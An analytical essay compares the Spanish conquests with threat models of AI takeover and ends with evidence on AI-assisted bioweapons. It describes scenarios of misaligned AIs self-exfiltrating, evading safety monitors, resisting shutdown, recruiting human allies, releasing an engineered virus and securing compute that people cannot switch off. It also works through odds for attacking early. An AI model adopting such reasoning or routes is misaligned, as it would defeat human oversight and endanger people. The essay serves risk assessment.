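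| 400 | 10,000 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 500 | 15,000 | 1 | 10,500 | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 102,000 | 2.0% |

A force of 400 falls just short of the threshold and wins no towns. A force of 2,000 wins the same ten towns as a force of 500, because there are no others to win. In the third row, the second town is cautious and its refusal stops the process, so the outsider has to face the empire with a tenth of the allies he might have had. He could restart the process by winning a battle, since the second town may then be willing to join a smaller force, but a defeat would make every town more cautious.

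By Kokotajlo's figures, the Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of their own side at the final siege of Tenochtitlan. The match with the first row proves nothing, because anyone can pick numbers that produce it. A better test is whether people joined and left when the model predicts they would.

Much of the war passes this test. In an early clash with the Tlaxcalans, Cortés lost one man and killed seventeen, but the attack was still a serious political threat because he had promised to protect his Totonac allies and could lose them if he looked weak. In 1521 the towns around the capital switched to his side one after another.

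The retreat of June 1520 fits Kokotajlo's model less well. Cortés had just lost most of his army, so anyone who followed him because he looked like the winner should have left. The Aztecs made Tlaxcala an offer, and according to Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*, Cortés would have been finished if the Tlaxcalans had accepted it. The article suggests that they refused because they hated the Aztecs and didn't trust them to keep their word. Tlaxcala would be the first town in the example, the one that backs a small force with poor prospects. The model explains well why later towns join, but the first town must have another reason.

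Coalitions also seem to have a size limit. One reader asked why nobody has conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Others replied that communication gets harder over long distances, and that a group holds together less well once its enemies are weak and far away. Large premodern empires seem to have peaked at around 60 million people, and the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. An AI takeover of the whole world would have to exceed this limit. Distance would hinder software less, but the AI's human followers could still fall out once they had nobody left to fight.

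### Why the allies joined

The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join the Spaniards early. According to Indigenous Mexico's *The Roots of Tlaxcalan Resentment*, they had been fighting limited wars with the Aztecs since 1450. The Aztecs also kept them under a trade embargo. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them, so they knew what Spanish weapons could do.

Resentment was strong inside the empire too. In *Income and inequality in the Aztec Empire*, Alfani and Carballo (2023) estimate that the richest 1 per cent received 41.8 per cent of all income. They argue that the provinces that had resisted Aztec expansion were treated more harshly, with higher taxes, and were the first to rebel and join the Spaniards. If they are right, this supports Kokotajlo on a question he and Barnett left open: whether people would have joined Cortés without an epidemic.

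Historians have increasingly told the war from the allies' side. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests, including a new edition of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" takes the Spanish point of view, because in many cases local leaders made the alliance. In another of the books, Stefan Rinke argues that the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to further their own political goals. He treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. In its review of *Seven Myths*, Publishers Weekly sums up Restall's view that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives".

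In Peru, the Spaniards' local allies stood to gain the throne. Some Inca generals helped Pizarro take Cuzco. When Manco Inca, their former puppet ruler, besieged the Spaniards there in 1536, they had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first, but the number grew to over 4,000 as two of his brothers and other nobles from his own faction joined them. Restall thinks Pizarro's forces would probably have been wiped out without this help. The brothers already knew what Spanish rule was like, so ignorance alone can't explain why they helped.

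Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler came out on top by playing the quarrelling Spaniards off against one another, as the Spaniards had done to them. He puts this down partly to the Spaniards' diplomatic skill and mostly to "other things", which he doesn't identify. But local rulers did use the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans destroyed an enemy they had fought for decades, and Inca noblewomen made strategic marriages with prominent Spaniards. The Incas also captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Several local rulers and nobles got what they wanted in the short run, but none ended up ruling the Spaniards.

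### What the allies received

The Tlaxcalans seem to have expected life in Tlaxcala to go on much as before, even if their Spanish allies became the strongest power in Mexico. They had good reason to expect this, because a dominant Mesoamerican city usually taxed its subjects but left their politics, religion and trade alone, as the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Spain, however, was building an empire that ruled directly.

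Tlaxcala did better than most, keeping some autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. Its soldiers helped the Spaniards conquer lands from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. But it had to keep pressing for what Cortés had promised. According to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, the city government commissioned a painted history of the alliance, the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, around 1552 as part of its effort to win privileges from the king. Ten years later the Tlaxcalans were still claiming that Cortés had promised them several towns and freedom from tribute.

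The Kaqchikels of Guatemala fared worse. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, arrived in 1524 with thousands of native warriors from Mexico and hoped to find another rivalry like the one between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs. The Kaqchikels joined him against the K'iche, the other large Maya group in the region. They later revolted against him, and one of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led a second revolt from 1533 to 1535, but neither drove the Spaniards out.

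Much of our evidence about the allies' motives comes from documents written to win rewards. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* notes that the reports in which Spaniards listed their services deliberately understated the native forces, while the Tlaxcalans claimed to have rescued Cortés during the siege. The Tlaxcalans also had reason to hide their early resistance. One of their histories shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys at a place where, as David Carballo points out, other sources describe fighting. A map by the neighbouring Otomi shows mounted Spaniards beheading the inhabitants. So the Tlaxcalans may have been more reluctant allies than their records suggest.

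### People with AI advisers

Kokotajlo expects an AI to find allies in much the same way. In his scenario, people with AI advisers fight a war against people without them. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers "somehow" become its real rulers. They then use the people who obey them to put down revolts by those who don't.

The first half of this story is easy to believe. A faction that fears defeat has a strong reason to accept an adviser that improves its planning, weapons or propaganda, and its neighbours would then have to find their own advisers or join the winning side. The second half, which the story covers with the word "somehow", is harder to believe, because people can follow an adviser's suggestions for years and still be able to dismiss it.

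In Mexico, the Spaniards had their own soldiers and support from Spain, and epidemics kept shrinking the allied peoples who might have checked them. AI advisers would have none of these advantages at first. To gain similar power, they would have to become so useful that their side could no longer run its army or its finances without them. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) mentions Kokotajlo's conquistador essays as an example of thinking about AI in political rather than economic terms. It describes autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. By this standard, a faction that could not survive its advisers' hostility has lost its autonomy, even if the advisers still follow every instruction.

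The essay also gives an example of how a few punishments can control a whole society. If a tyrant sometimes executes people who seem disloyal, his subjects may start punishing dissidents themselves to prove their own loyalty. AI advisers could rule through people this way even if most of those people wanted the advisers gone.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, only one side has advisers, although the other would surely want them too. He thinks a takeover could still happen in a world full of AIs under human control if one AI were somewhat better than the rest. He also expects AIs to cooperate well enough to take power while competing fiercely with each other, as the conquistadors did. But the conquistadors shared a language, a religion and a king, and AIs built by rival companies might have much less in common.

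### Factions that refuse the outsider

A society can be bitterly divided and still have nobody willing to help a particular outsider. Many of the Aztecs' subject cities stayed loyal, others tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later abandoned him. In Yucatán, Restall writes, the Spaniards searched desperately for a division they could exploit. They formed only unreliable alliances with local dynasties and never controlled the whole peninsula.

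Japan is a harder case for Kokotajlo. In the 1860s several powerful domains fought the shogun's government, and both sides bought foreign weapons. The government fell, but no foreign power came to rule the country. One explanation, from the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, is that the Japanese were at least as experienced and skilled in diplomacy as the Westerners. If so, a divided society can use an outsider safely when it understands what the outsider is likely to do.

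Kokotajlo could reply that an attacker needs only one willing faction to start with and can keep looking until he finds it. The Spaniards did this, and Restall calls the search for native allies one of their standard procedures. They could keep asking after a refusal, since a faction that turned them away could seldom warn the whole continent. An AI might get fewer chances, because the first person to refuse could report it to people able to shut it down.

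Local rulers could also take the Spaniards for a familiar kind of war band, one that wanted tribute and that they knew how to bargain with. A misaligned AI that people took for an ordinary product would have the same advantage, but it would lose much of it if they learned that it was seeking power. Judging the risk therefore means asking which factions would accept help from an AI and what they would believe about it at the time.

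### How many expeditions failed

Kokotajlo's three cases are all successes, which are much easier to find in history books than failures. He replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that there "weren't any other Indian Oceans for the Portuguese to fail at conquering". On this count, small forces won all three times. But he guesses that another half dozen to a dozen expeditions starved in the Americas, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. Including those lowers the success rate to between 20 and 33 per cent.

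His guess may be too low, since historians pay little attention to failures. In 1534 Alvarado tried to seize the northern Inca empire. Many of the native people he took with him died in the snow of the Andes, and when he got across he found that Diego de Almagro, another conquistador, had already founded a Spanish town at Quito. According to Dyck, most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this expedition only in passing. Still, Alvarado lost to the weather and a rival Spaniard, so his failure doesn't show that the Incas could have stopped him.

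The most important missing cases are large societies that small forces never overthrew. Portuguese ships reached China and Japan within a few decades of Albuquerque's campaign, but Portugal conquered neither. Kokotajlo was therefore wrong to suggest that there were no places left where the Portuguese could fail. A fair count would include every large state that such expeditions reached, whether or not they attacked it.

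These omissions barely weaken Kokotajlo's conclusion, which is only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region. One clear success is enough to show that. But we can't use his cases to estimate how likely an AI would be to succeed.

Even a low success rate could be alarming if there were many attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. If each had a 20 per cent chance, that would rise to 89 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent. Atahualpa seems to have known nothing of how Cortés had captured Moctezuma, but a failed AI takeover would probably become known around the world and put people on their guard. Attackers can learn too, as Pizarro did from Cortés.

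### Whether the claim is too weak

Kokotajlo's reply to Barnett, that the necessary disarray is common, raises a new problem. Nearly every large society has factions that would like to overthrow its rulers, yet small groups of outsiders hardly ever take one over, so division alone can't explain why the Aztecs and Incas fell.

One reader argued that the Aztec and Inca empires were relatively new and very unpopular. That would help explain their fall, but it would make them less ordinary than Kokotajlo's argument requires. Another obvious explanation is that the Spaniards had something their allies badly wanted, and the long wars between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs suggest that neither side could easily win without it. If so, an AI would be dangerous to a divided society only if it could offer one faction a similar advantage.

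Dyck calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. If Rinke and Restall are right, one large native coalition defeated another, with a small band of foreigners fighting on the winning side. That makes the victory much less surprising than Kokotajlo makes it sound. It is still surprising that the Spaniards, who made up about 1 per cent of the winning side, came to rule the rest, and an AI with human allies would likewise have to come to rule them.

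Some readers doubted that the Spaniards had conquered Mexico or Peru so quickly, since most of the population lived outside their direct control for a long time. Kokotajlo answered that a people has been conquered once it no longer has a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. By this definition, the Tlaxcalans had their best chance in July 1520, when a few hundred wounded Spaniards took shelter in their territory, but they still saw the Aztecs as the greater danger.

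## The view that an AI would create these conditions or manage without them

Cortés created some of his advantages himself. In the summer of 1519, according to the soldier Bernal Díaz, he persuaded the Totonacs to arrest Moctezuma's tax collectors, then secretly freed two of them and sent them home with a friendly message. The Totonacs could no longer make peace with the Aztecs and needed his protection, while Moctezuma had some reason to think well of him. The Totonacs already resented the Aztecs, and Cortés turned that resentment into a rebellion with very little effort.

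Some writers on AI risk expect a capable AI to create such conditions on a far larger scale by setting governments against each other, recruiting people to help it and, if necessary, causing an epidemic. Others think it could take over without these conditions, either because it would have enough copies of itself or because people would hand over control voluntarily. If any of these writers is right, we can't take much comfort in our society being healthier than Mexico was in 1520.

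### A scenario of competing AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) relies heavily on conditions that AI creates. Kokotajlo leads this forecasting group and helped to choose the events of the story. The new story changes two things in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the year before: three American companies are almost level in the race to build advanced AI, and the most capable AI resists when people try to shut it down. Kokotajlo now thinks the earlier story was wrong to have the AI give up quietly. The new story keeps the 2027 dates to make comparison easier, but they are not the group's central forecast.

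At the start of the story, OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are racing each other. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is six months behind and catches up by stealing an American model. No AI caused this rivalry, so the condition is already present. An AI working for a hospital network removes a safety check from medicine-dispensing software, and four patients die. These first deaths help the defenders, because public anger pushes Congress to demand access to the companies' models and fund safety research.

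In September OpenBrain's new model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and expects its developers to find out. It could copy itself out of the company, but would then have few computers and no powerful allies. Instead it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it. At the Chinese company DeepCent it meets Deep-1, another misaligned AI, which already runs most of the company's research and agrees to cooperate. A leaked memo exposes Agent-4 in October, and the American president has it shut down. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but Agent-4 has already hidden others elsewhere.

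In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance and offering to help them keep up. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4 and offers a share of its computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the inspections and cautiously begin to use Agent-4.

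Agent-4 meanwhile helps criminal groups, and some governments come to rely on it for policing and cyberdefence. Agent-4 creates this condition itself, and it is the closest parallel in the story to an epidemic. A crime wave kills far fewer people than smallpox did, but it makes governments desperate enough to give an outsider power over their affairs.

| Stage | Work of disease | Allies | Divided rulers |
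|---|---|---|---|
| January to August | None, and the hospital deaths strengthen oversight | None | Rival companies, and the United States against China (present) |
| September and October | None | Chinese hackers, unknowingly, and the AI Deep-1 | The same rivalry, which lets Agent-4 move to China (present) |
| November | Crime (created), with biological weapons in preparation | More than a dozen governments, criminals and terrorists | Distrust of the United States (present, but made worse by the AIs) |
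| December | A threat of war and biological attack that the AIs never carry out | The same governments | Iran, Russia and China against the United States, until a treaty |

By the end of November, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, control or can interfere with many countries' weapons, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI progress continues. But the United States limits its retaliation on the advice of Elara-3, an AI that is on its side. The misaligned AIs conclude that they probably can't start a war big enough to cripple society's defences, so they strike a bargain in which people keep the Earth and the two AIs get three quarters of the rest of the universe. Only the highest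 levels of the American government know about this bargain. Governments also sign an arms control treaty, and a new AI enforces both agreements.

This outcome gives Barnett some support. The AIs have plenty of allies and the rulers are badly divided, yet the AIs expect to lose because they can't produce enough disorder. But the story's author believes they would have succeeded with more time before Elara-3 overtook them. He also chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model than a world war. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out such a crisis.

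### The epidemic in Yudkowsky and Soares's story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give disease a much larger part in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide describes the plot, in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and leaves it to work on mathematical problems overnight. Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the safety monitors no longer recognise dangerous thoughts. Galvanic doesn't notice the change and sells Sable to other companies.

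Sable then steals a copy of itself and runs it unwatched on 2,000 specialised chips. It befriends lonely people, bribes researchers and supplies criminals with tools. It therefore has local allies well before any disaster, though many don't know what they are helping. Its greatest worry is that somebody else will build a rival AI. It sabotages several companies but can't reach some military laboratories, whose computers have no outside connection. So it looks for a way to weaken human control without damaging the machines it depends on.

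Sable chooses an engineered virus, which spreads as a mild illness and later causes cancer. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, confirms that the disease is meant to make people turn to the AI for a cure. Six months later a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, whom The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes as the first targets. Every suitable chip in the world is running a version of Sable to work out treatments for individual patients, and nobody objects any more to replacing workers with machines. The cancers return, robots take over the jobs of the dead, and eventually Sable learns to redesign itself and has no further use for people.

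A death rate of a tenth is the bottom of McCaa's range for Mexico in 1520. Sable's power comes from the survivors, who need it to stay alive, and from its ability to choose which of them to save, not from the deaths alone. Cortés claimed a similar hold over his stricken allies, but he couldn't cure anybody. Division among rulers matters much less in the story than the epidemic Sable creates. The epidemic supplies most of what Sable lacks, because it turns victims into allies and also delays rival AI projects.

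The book's argument doesn't depend on the epidemic, though. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and easily understood story. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and moved straight from the test run to superintelligence. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would manage without any of the conquerors' three advantages.

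### Enough copies to do without an epidemic

Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs need not be cleverer than people if there are enough of them. His starting point in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, is that it takes far more computing to train an AI than to run it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore own enough chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such a system might need, and supposes that it arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 arithmetical operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 a second:

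10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computing could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, reserves included. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run each copy on fewer chips, which might bring their number into the billions.

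The total depends heavily on how much computing it takes to run a copy. Karnofsky assumes a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure, the total falls to about 30 million, which is still a very large workforce. He adds that using all of her central assumptions would give a higher total than his, because training would also take more computing.

These AIs would have no bodies, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. They would need what he calls a headquarters, a place with computers that people can't or won't shut down. They might get one by persuading or threatening people into renting property for them, by deceiving the company that runs them, or by making a deal with a government. So despite their numbers, Karnofsky's AIs would still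 need some allies at the beginning, when they are easiest to stop, though far fewer than Cortés needed.

Restricting AI to a few copies might not help either. If the world had plenty of suitable chips and few AIs using them, a single escaped system could multiply quickly. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, compares this situation to dry tinder.

One critic, a self-described non-specialist, doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new AI workers to use within a year. Somebody would have to organise them, and a new drug or machine would still need factories, trials and regulators' approval. At 2021 prices, training the AI would alone have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic therefore expected governments to pay for the AI and want it for military purposes, and rival countries to try to steal or destroy it.

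These objections mostly affect the speed of events. AIs that made their money by trading or stealing would not need factories at first, and a military laboratory with its own power supply and strong defences might make an excellent headquarters. The critic still found a takeover plausible and didn't think it depended on such large numbers.

Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would act together is more doubtful. He makes it at the outset to ask what would follow, and he uses it to dismiss the hope that AIs belonging to different companies and countries would keep each other in check. If the AIs don't all unite, the relevant number is the size of the largest group that does.

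His argument also doesn't fit the conquest analogy well. It relies on adding up the population and resources on each side, which is the way of thinking about power that Kokotajlo wanted to replace. A workforce that rivals humanity's is no longer a small force, and we can see that it could be dangerous without the example of Cortés.

### Losing control without a conquest

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a takeover that needs no attacker and no planning by an AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at the work people do, competition pushes companies and states to use it, which gives them less reason to care what people want. Formal powers such as the vote may survive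 for a while but count for less. The process also reinforces itself, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed them down.

Tlaxcala's treatment after the conquest shows how the mechanism could work. The Spaniards had strong reason to keep the Tlaxcalans happy while they needed an army to take Tenochtitlan, and much less reason after the city fell. Tlaxcala may have kept some autonomy only because the Spaniards still wanted its soldiers for other campaigns.

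It is unclear whether such a process would count as an AI takeover, because most people might agree to every step and object only to the result. It might also be reversible. If the AIs still did as they were told, a government could order companies to employ people again or limit what machines may decide. Kulveit and his colleagues answer that a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. Their argument doesn't depend on disease or traitors, but it does depend on division among rulers, because much of the competitive pressure would disappear if governments could agree on common limits.

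Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a slow route in *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website. AI spreads through the economy without any great breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it appears. Then, on an otherwise ordinary day, the AIs reach the point where they could push people aside if they acted together. In this version, people have already given away most of their power before the AIs attack.

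### Why an AI might attack too early

Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well for a long time, like a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. Cortés, by contrast, attacked when he might easily have lost, because he wanted to conquer Mexico before another Spaniard could. Another essay on the conquest analogy argues that AIs with rivals could find themselves in the same position. A group of AIs that waits grows stronger relative to people, but another group may seize valuable, lightly defended data centres in the meantime. Human allies can lead a group to attack by making it able to do so sooner, though it may then be too weak to win.

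An AI might attack despite bad odds if waiting would make them worse. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year if no rival had overtaken it and its developers had not replaced it by then. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be overtaken or replaced, waiting gives it only a 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, chance of winning. It does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. If the chance of being overtaken or replaced is only 50 per cent, waiting gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it should wait unless human allies can raise its present chance above that.

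The two AIs in the AI Futures scenario are in this position. They have a 10 per cent chance and know that Elara-3 will soon be far ahead of them. They choose a third option and offer a deal, which works only because all the parties believe they can trust the AI that will enforce it. Without an enforcer that the parties trust, a weak AI with strong rivals would have much more reason to gamble.

Sable also acts partly out of fear of rivals, but it wins because none of them has caught up with it yet. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly for realism. Their story would be quite different with three or four such AIs, because the others might attack first or warn people.

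The argument offers limited hope. The Aztecs might have beaten Cortés, but more Spaniards would have followed, and the Aztecs had little chance of keeping them all out in the long run. Defeating the first AI that tried to take over would likewise gain time, but this would help only if people used it to make the next attempt harder.

### Whether the scenarios are evidence

Sable's plan succeeds because the story was written that way. Nobody can check whether it would work in reality, the way historians can check whether the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés before smallpox arrived. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering theoretical arguments, parables and a long piece of fiction instead of evidence.

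Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this description of their story. They say they picked it because it was plausible and easy to write, and that any particular detail is probably wrong. They compare the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, where we can predict that we will lose but not which moves it will make. They would rather have written ten stories or a hundred, all with the same ending.

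This is a reasonable defence of an unlikely story. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plot has only an 11 per cent chance. Many different plots could still make the ending likely, but only if they fail for different reasons, and the ones here share a step. Agent-4 hides on other people's servers and then moves to willing countries, Sable runs on chips that nobody is watching, and Karnofsky's AIs set up a headquarters. In each case the AI gets hold of computers that people can't or won't switch off. If we could reliably prevent that, all three plots would fail. Only gradual disempowerment doesn't need this step, since nobody in it is trying to switch anything off.

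The chess comparison also assumes that the game against a much stronger player has already begun. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the time before the game begins. The reviewer expects a number of chances to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence and thinks most of our effort should go into using them.

The AI Futures scenario has the same weakness, and its author seems to know it. He had already borrowed the idea of an AI that enforces a treaty from *AI 2027*. He tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and finished with one very like an ending of *AI 2027*. He can't tell whether the similarity reflects a real feature of the world or his own lack of imagination.

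A more basic objection is that the reasoning is circular. Kokotajlo used Cortés to show that an attacker with a moderate advantage can win. But Agent-4 is far better than the best human experts at hacking and biology, and Sable can design a new disease while sabotaging companies around the world. An AI that could create the conquerors' advantages by causing an epidemic and recruiting governments would already have the kind of power that the conquests were supposed to show it didn't need.

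The best reply is that an AI might be very good at causing harm and still be weak in other ways. The AI Futures Project scenario points out that attack is easier than defence in some fields, and that an AI with no scruples can concentrate on those. It also doesn't need anyone's permission. Such an AI might be able to start a disaster but not to govern afterward. It would then face the conquerors' problem of turning other people's misfortune into power, so their history would be relevant again.

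Creating a condition can also take less strength than the objection implies. Cortés needed only a few hundred men and a trick to start the Totonac rebellion, because the Totonacs already hated the tax collectors. Agent-4 gains most of its allies by exploiting an existing distrust of the United States. But this reply makes the third view depend on the second, because an AI of moderate strength can make existing divisions worse but can't be sure of producing them where there are none.

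The comparison with the conquests is therefore most useful for AIs of intermediate strength, which could exploit or worsen a crisis but are too weak to win without one. Its usefulness also depends on how long AI stays at that level. If AI passes through it in a few weeks, as in the quicker version of Sable's story, alliances and rivalries will have little time to matter. If it takes years, several AIs may be at that level at once, and the early-strike argument becomes much more important. Testing what current models can do in biology and hacking helps us estimate how near they are to that level, but not how quickly they would pass through it.

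### What a failed attempt would show

These arguments lead to different expectations about what we will see before any successful takeover. If AIs fear their rivals, some should attempt a takeover too early and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's story contains no such failure. Sable is careful from its first night, when it avoids solving a famous mathematical problem because the proof would attract attention. Karnofsky expects something in between, where people occasionally catch AIs stealing, lying or breaking into computers, but keep using them.

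A failed takeover attempt would thus be evidence that at least some AIs don't wait until they are sure of winning, but not good evidence that later attempts would fail. Cortés conquered the Aztecs a year after they defeated him. A later AI would probably be more capable than the first, and it might have read about the first one's mistakes.

We would learn more from the cause of the failure than from the failure itself. If the AI was caught because the first few people it approached reported it, we would have some reason to think that local allies are hard to find. If it had recruited plenty of helpers and lost only because its developers happened to replace it that week, we should be more worried than before. The public reaction would also matter. In the AI Futures scenario, the hospital deaths prepared people to take the leaked memo about Agent-4 seriously, even though the deaths were not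 part of any takeover plan.

A long period without any attempts would be harder to interpret. It might mean that AIs don't want to take over, or that those that do are waiting for better odds, and observers might not be able to tell which.

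## What could disable a modern society as epidemics did

An AI that was waiting for better odds would gain most from a disaster that weakened people and spared its own machines. Smallpox came fairly close to doing this for the Spaniards in Mexico. It had four effects that are easy to lump together:

1. **Mass incapacity.** *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* describes populations so weakened by infection and prostration that they could hardly resist. The sick matter here as much as the dead.
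2. **Harm to one side more than the other.** Most of the Spaniards were immune.
3. **Loss of leaders.** The deaths of rulers left successors with little time to secure their power.
4. **Loss of confidence.** According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, it demoralised the Aztecs to lose chiefs to smallpox and not to the Spaniards. *Mathematical epidemiology is not an oxymoron* adds that they thought a divine force favoured the invaders. Both are brief remarks in medical articles, and the Aztecs went on to fight a long siege, so this effect has the weakest evidence.

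The deadliest epidemic is not always the most useful to an attacker. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 together killed 7 to 17 million people. That is probably more than smallpox killed in 1520, but the Spaniards already ruled Mexico by 1545.

Nobody has measured the modern candidates side by side, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

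| Candidate | Mass incapacity | Harm to one side | Loss of leaders | Loss of confidence | Present or created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico, for comparison | High | Spared Spaniards but not their allies | High | Uncertain | Created by the Spaniards' arrival |
| Engineered disease | High | Spares machines but not the people who run them | Possible | High | Created |
| Disruption of networks and infrastructure | High but probably short | Low, because AI needs them too | Isolates leaders | Medium | Weaknesses present, disruption created |
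| Failure of shared AI systems | Medium and rising | Low, unless an AI withdraws on purpose | Low | Medium | Dependence partly present, failure created |
| Mass unemployment | Low | High | Low | High | Created |
| Loss of shared information | Low | Medium | Isolates leaders | High | Partly present |

### Engineered disease

A new disease is the only candidate that could plausibly have all four effects, but somebody would have to make it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. A natural epidemic might work instead, but an attacker couldn't count on one happening at the right moment.

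People have seldom succeeded in using disease as a weapon. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox through blankets, but it is unclear whether the plan killed anyone, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* David Manheim, a researcher quoted there, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have the expertise. A misaligned AI might have both the motive and the knowledge, but it would still need somebody to do the laboratory work. The best evidence on this point concerns how much AI helps beginners.

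*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

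So few people succeeded that this is weak evidence against a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result fits a modest benefit best, but AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group did get further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

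These results were surprising because AI models already did so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Laboratory work may depend on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, as Homeland Security Newswire reported in November 2026. If bad advice explains the results, they are less reassuring, because newer models will probably make fewer mistakes.

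The beginners may also have made poor use of the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a test of 322 difficult questions about virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent and beginners with AI 28 per cent, but the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves. A misaligned AI could give a beginner instructions without waiting for the right question, or pay a trained scientist who didn't know the purpose of the work. Hong and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

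The companies that train the most capable AI models run their own tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In June 2026 it treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

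In November Anthropic decided that the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 to plan research. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it. He also doubts that these tests would give warning before a model became dangerous.

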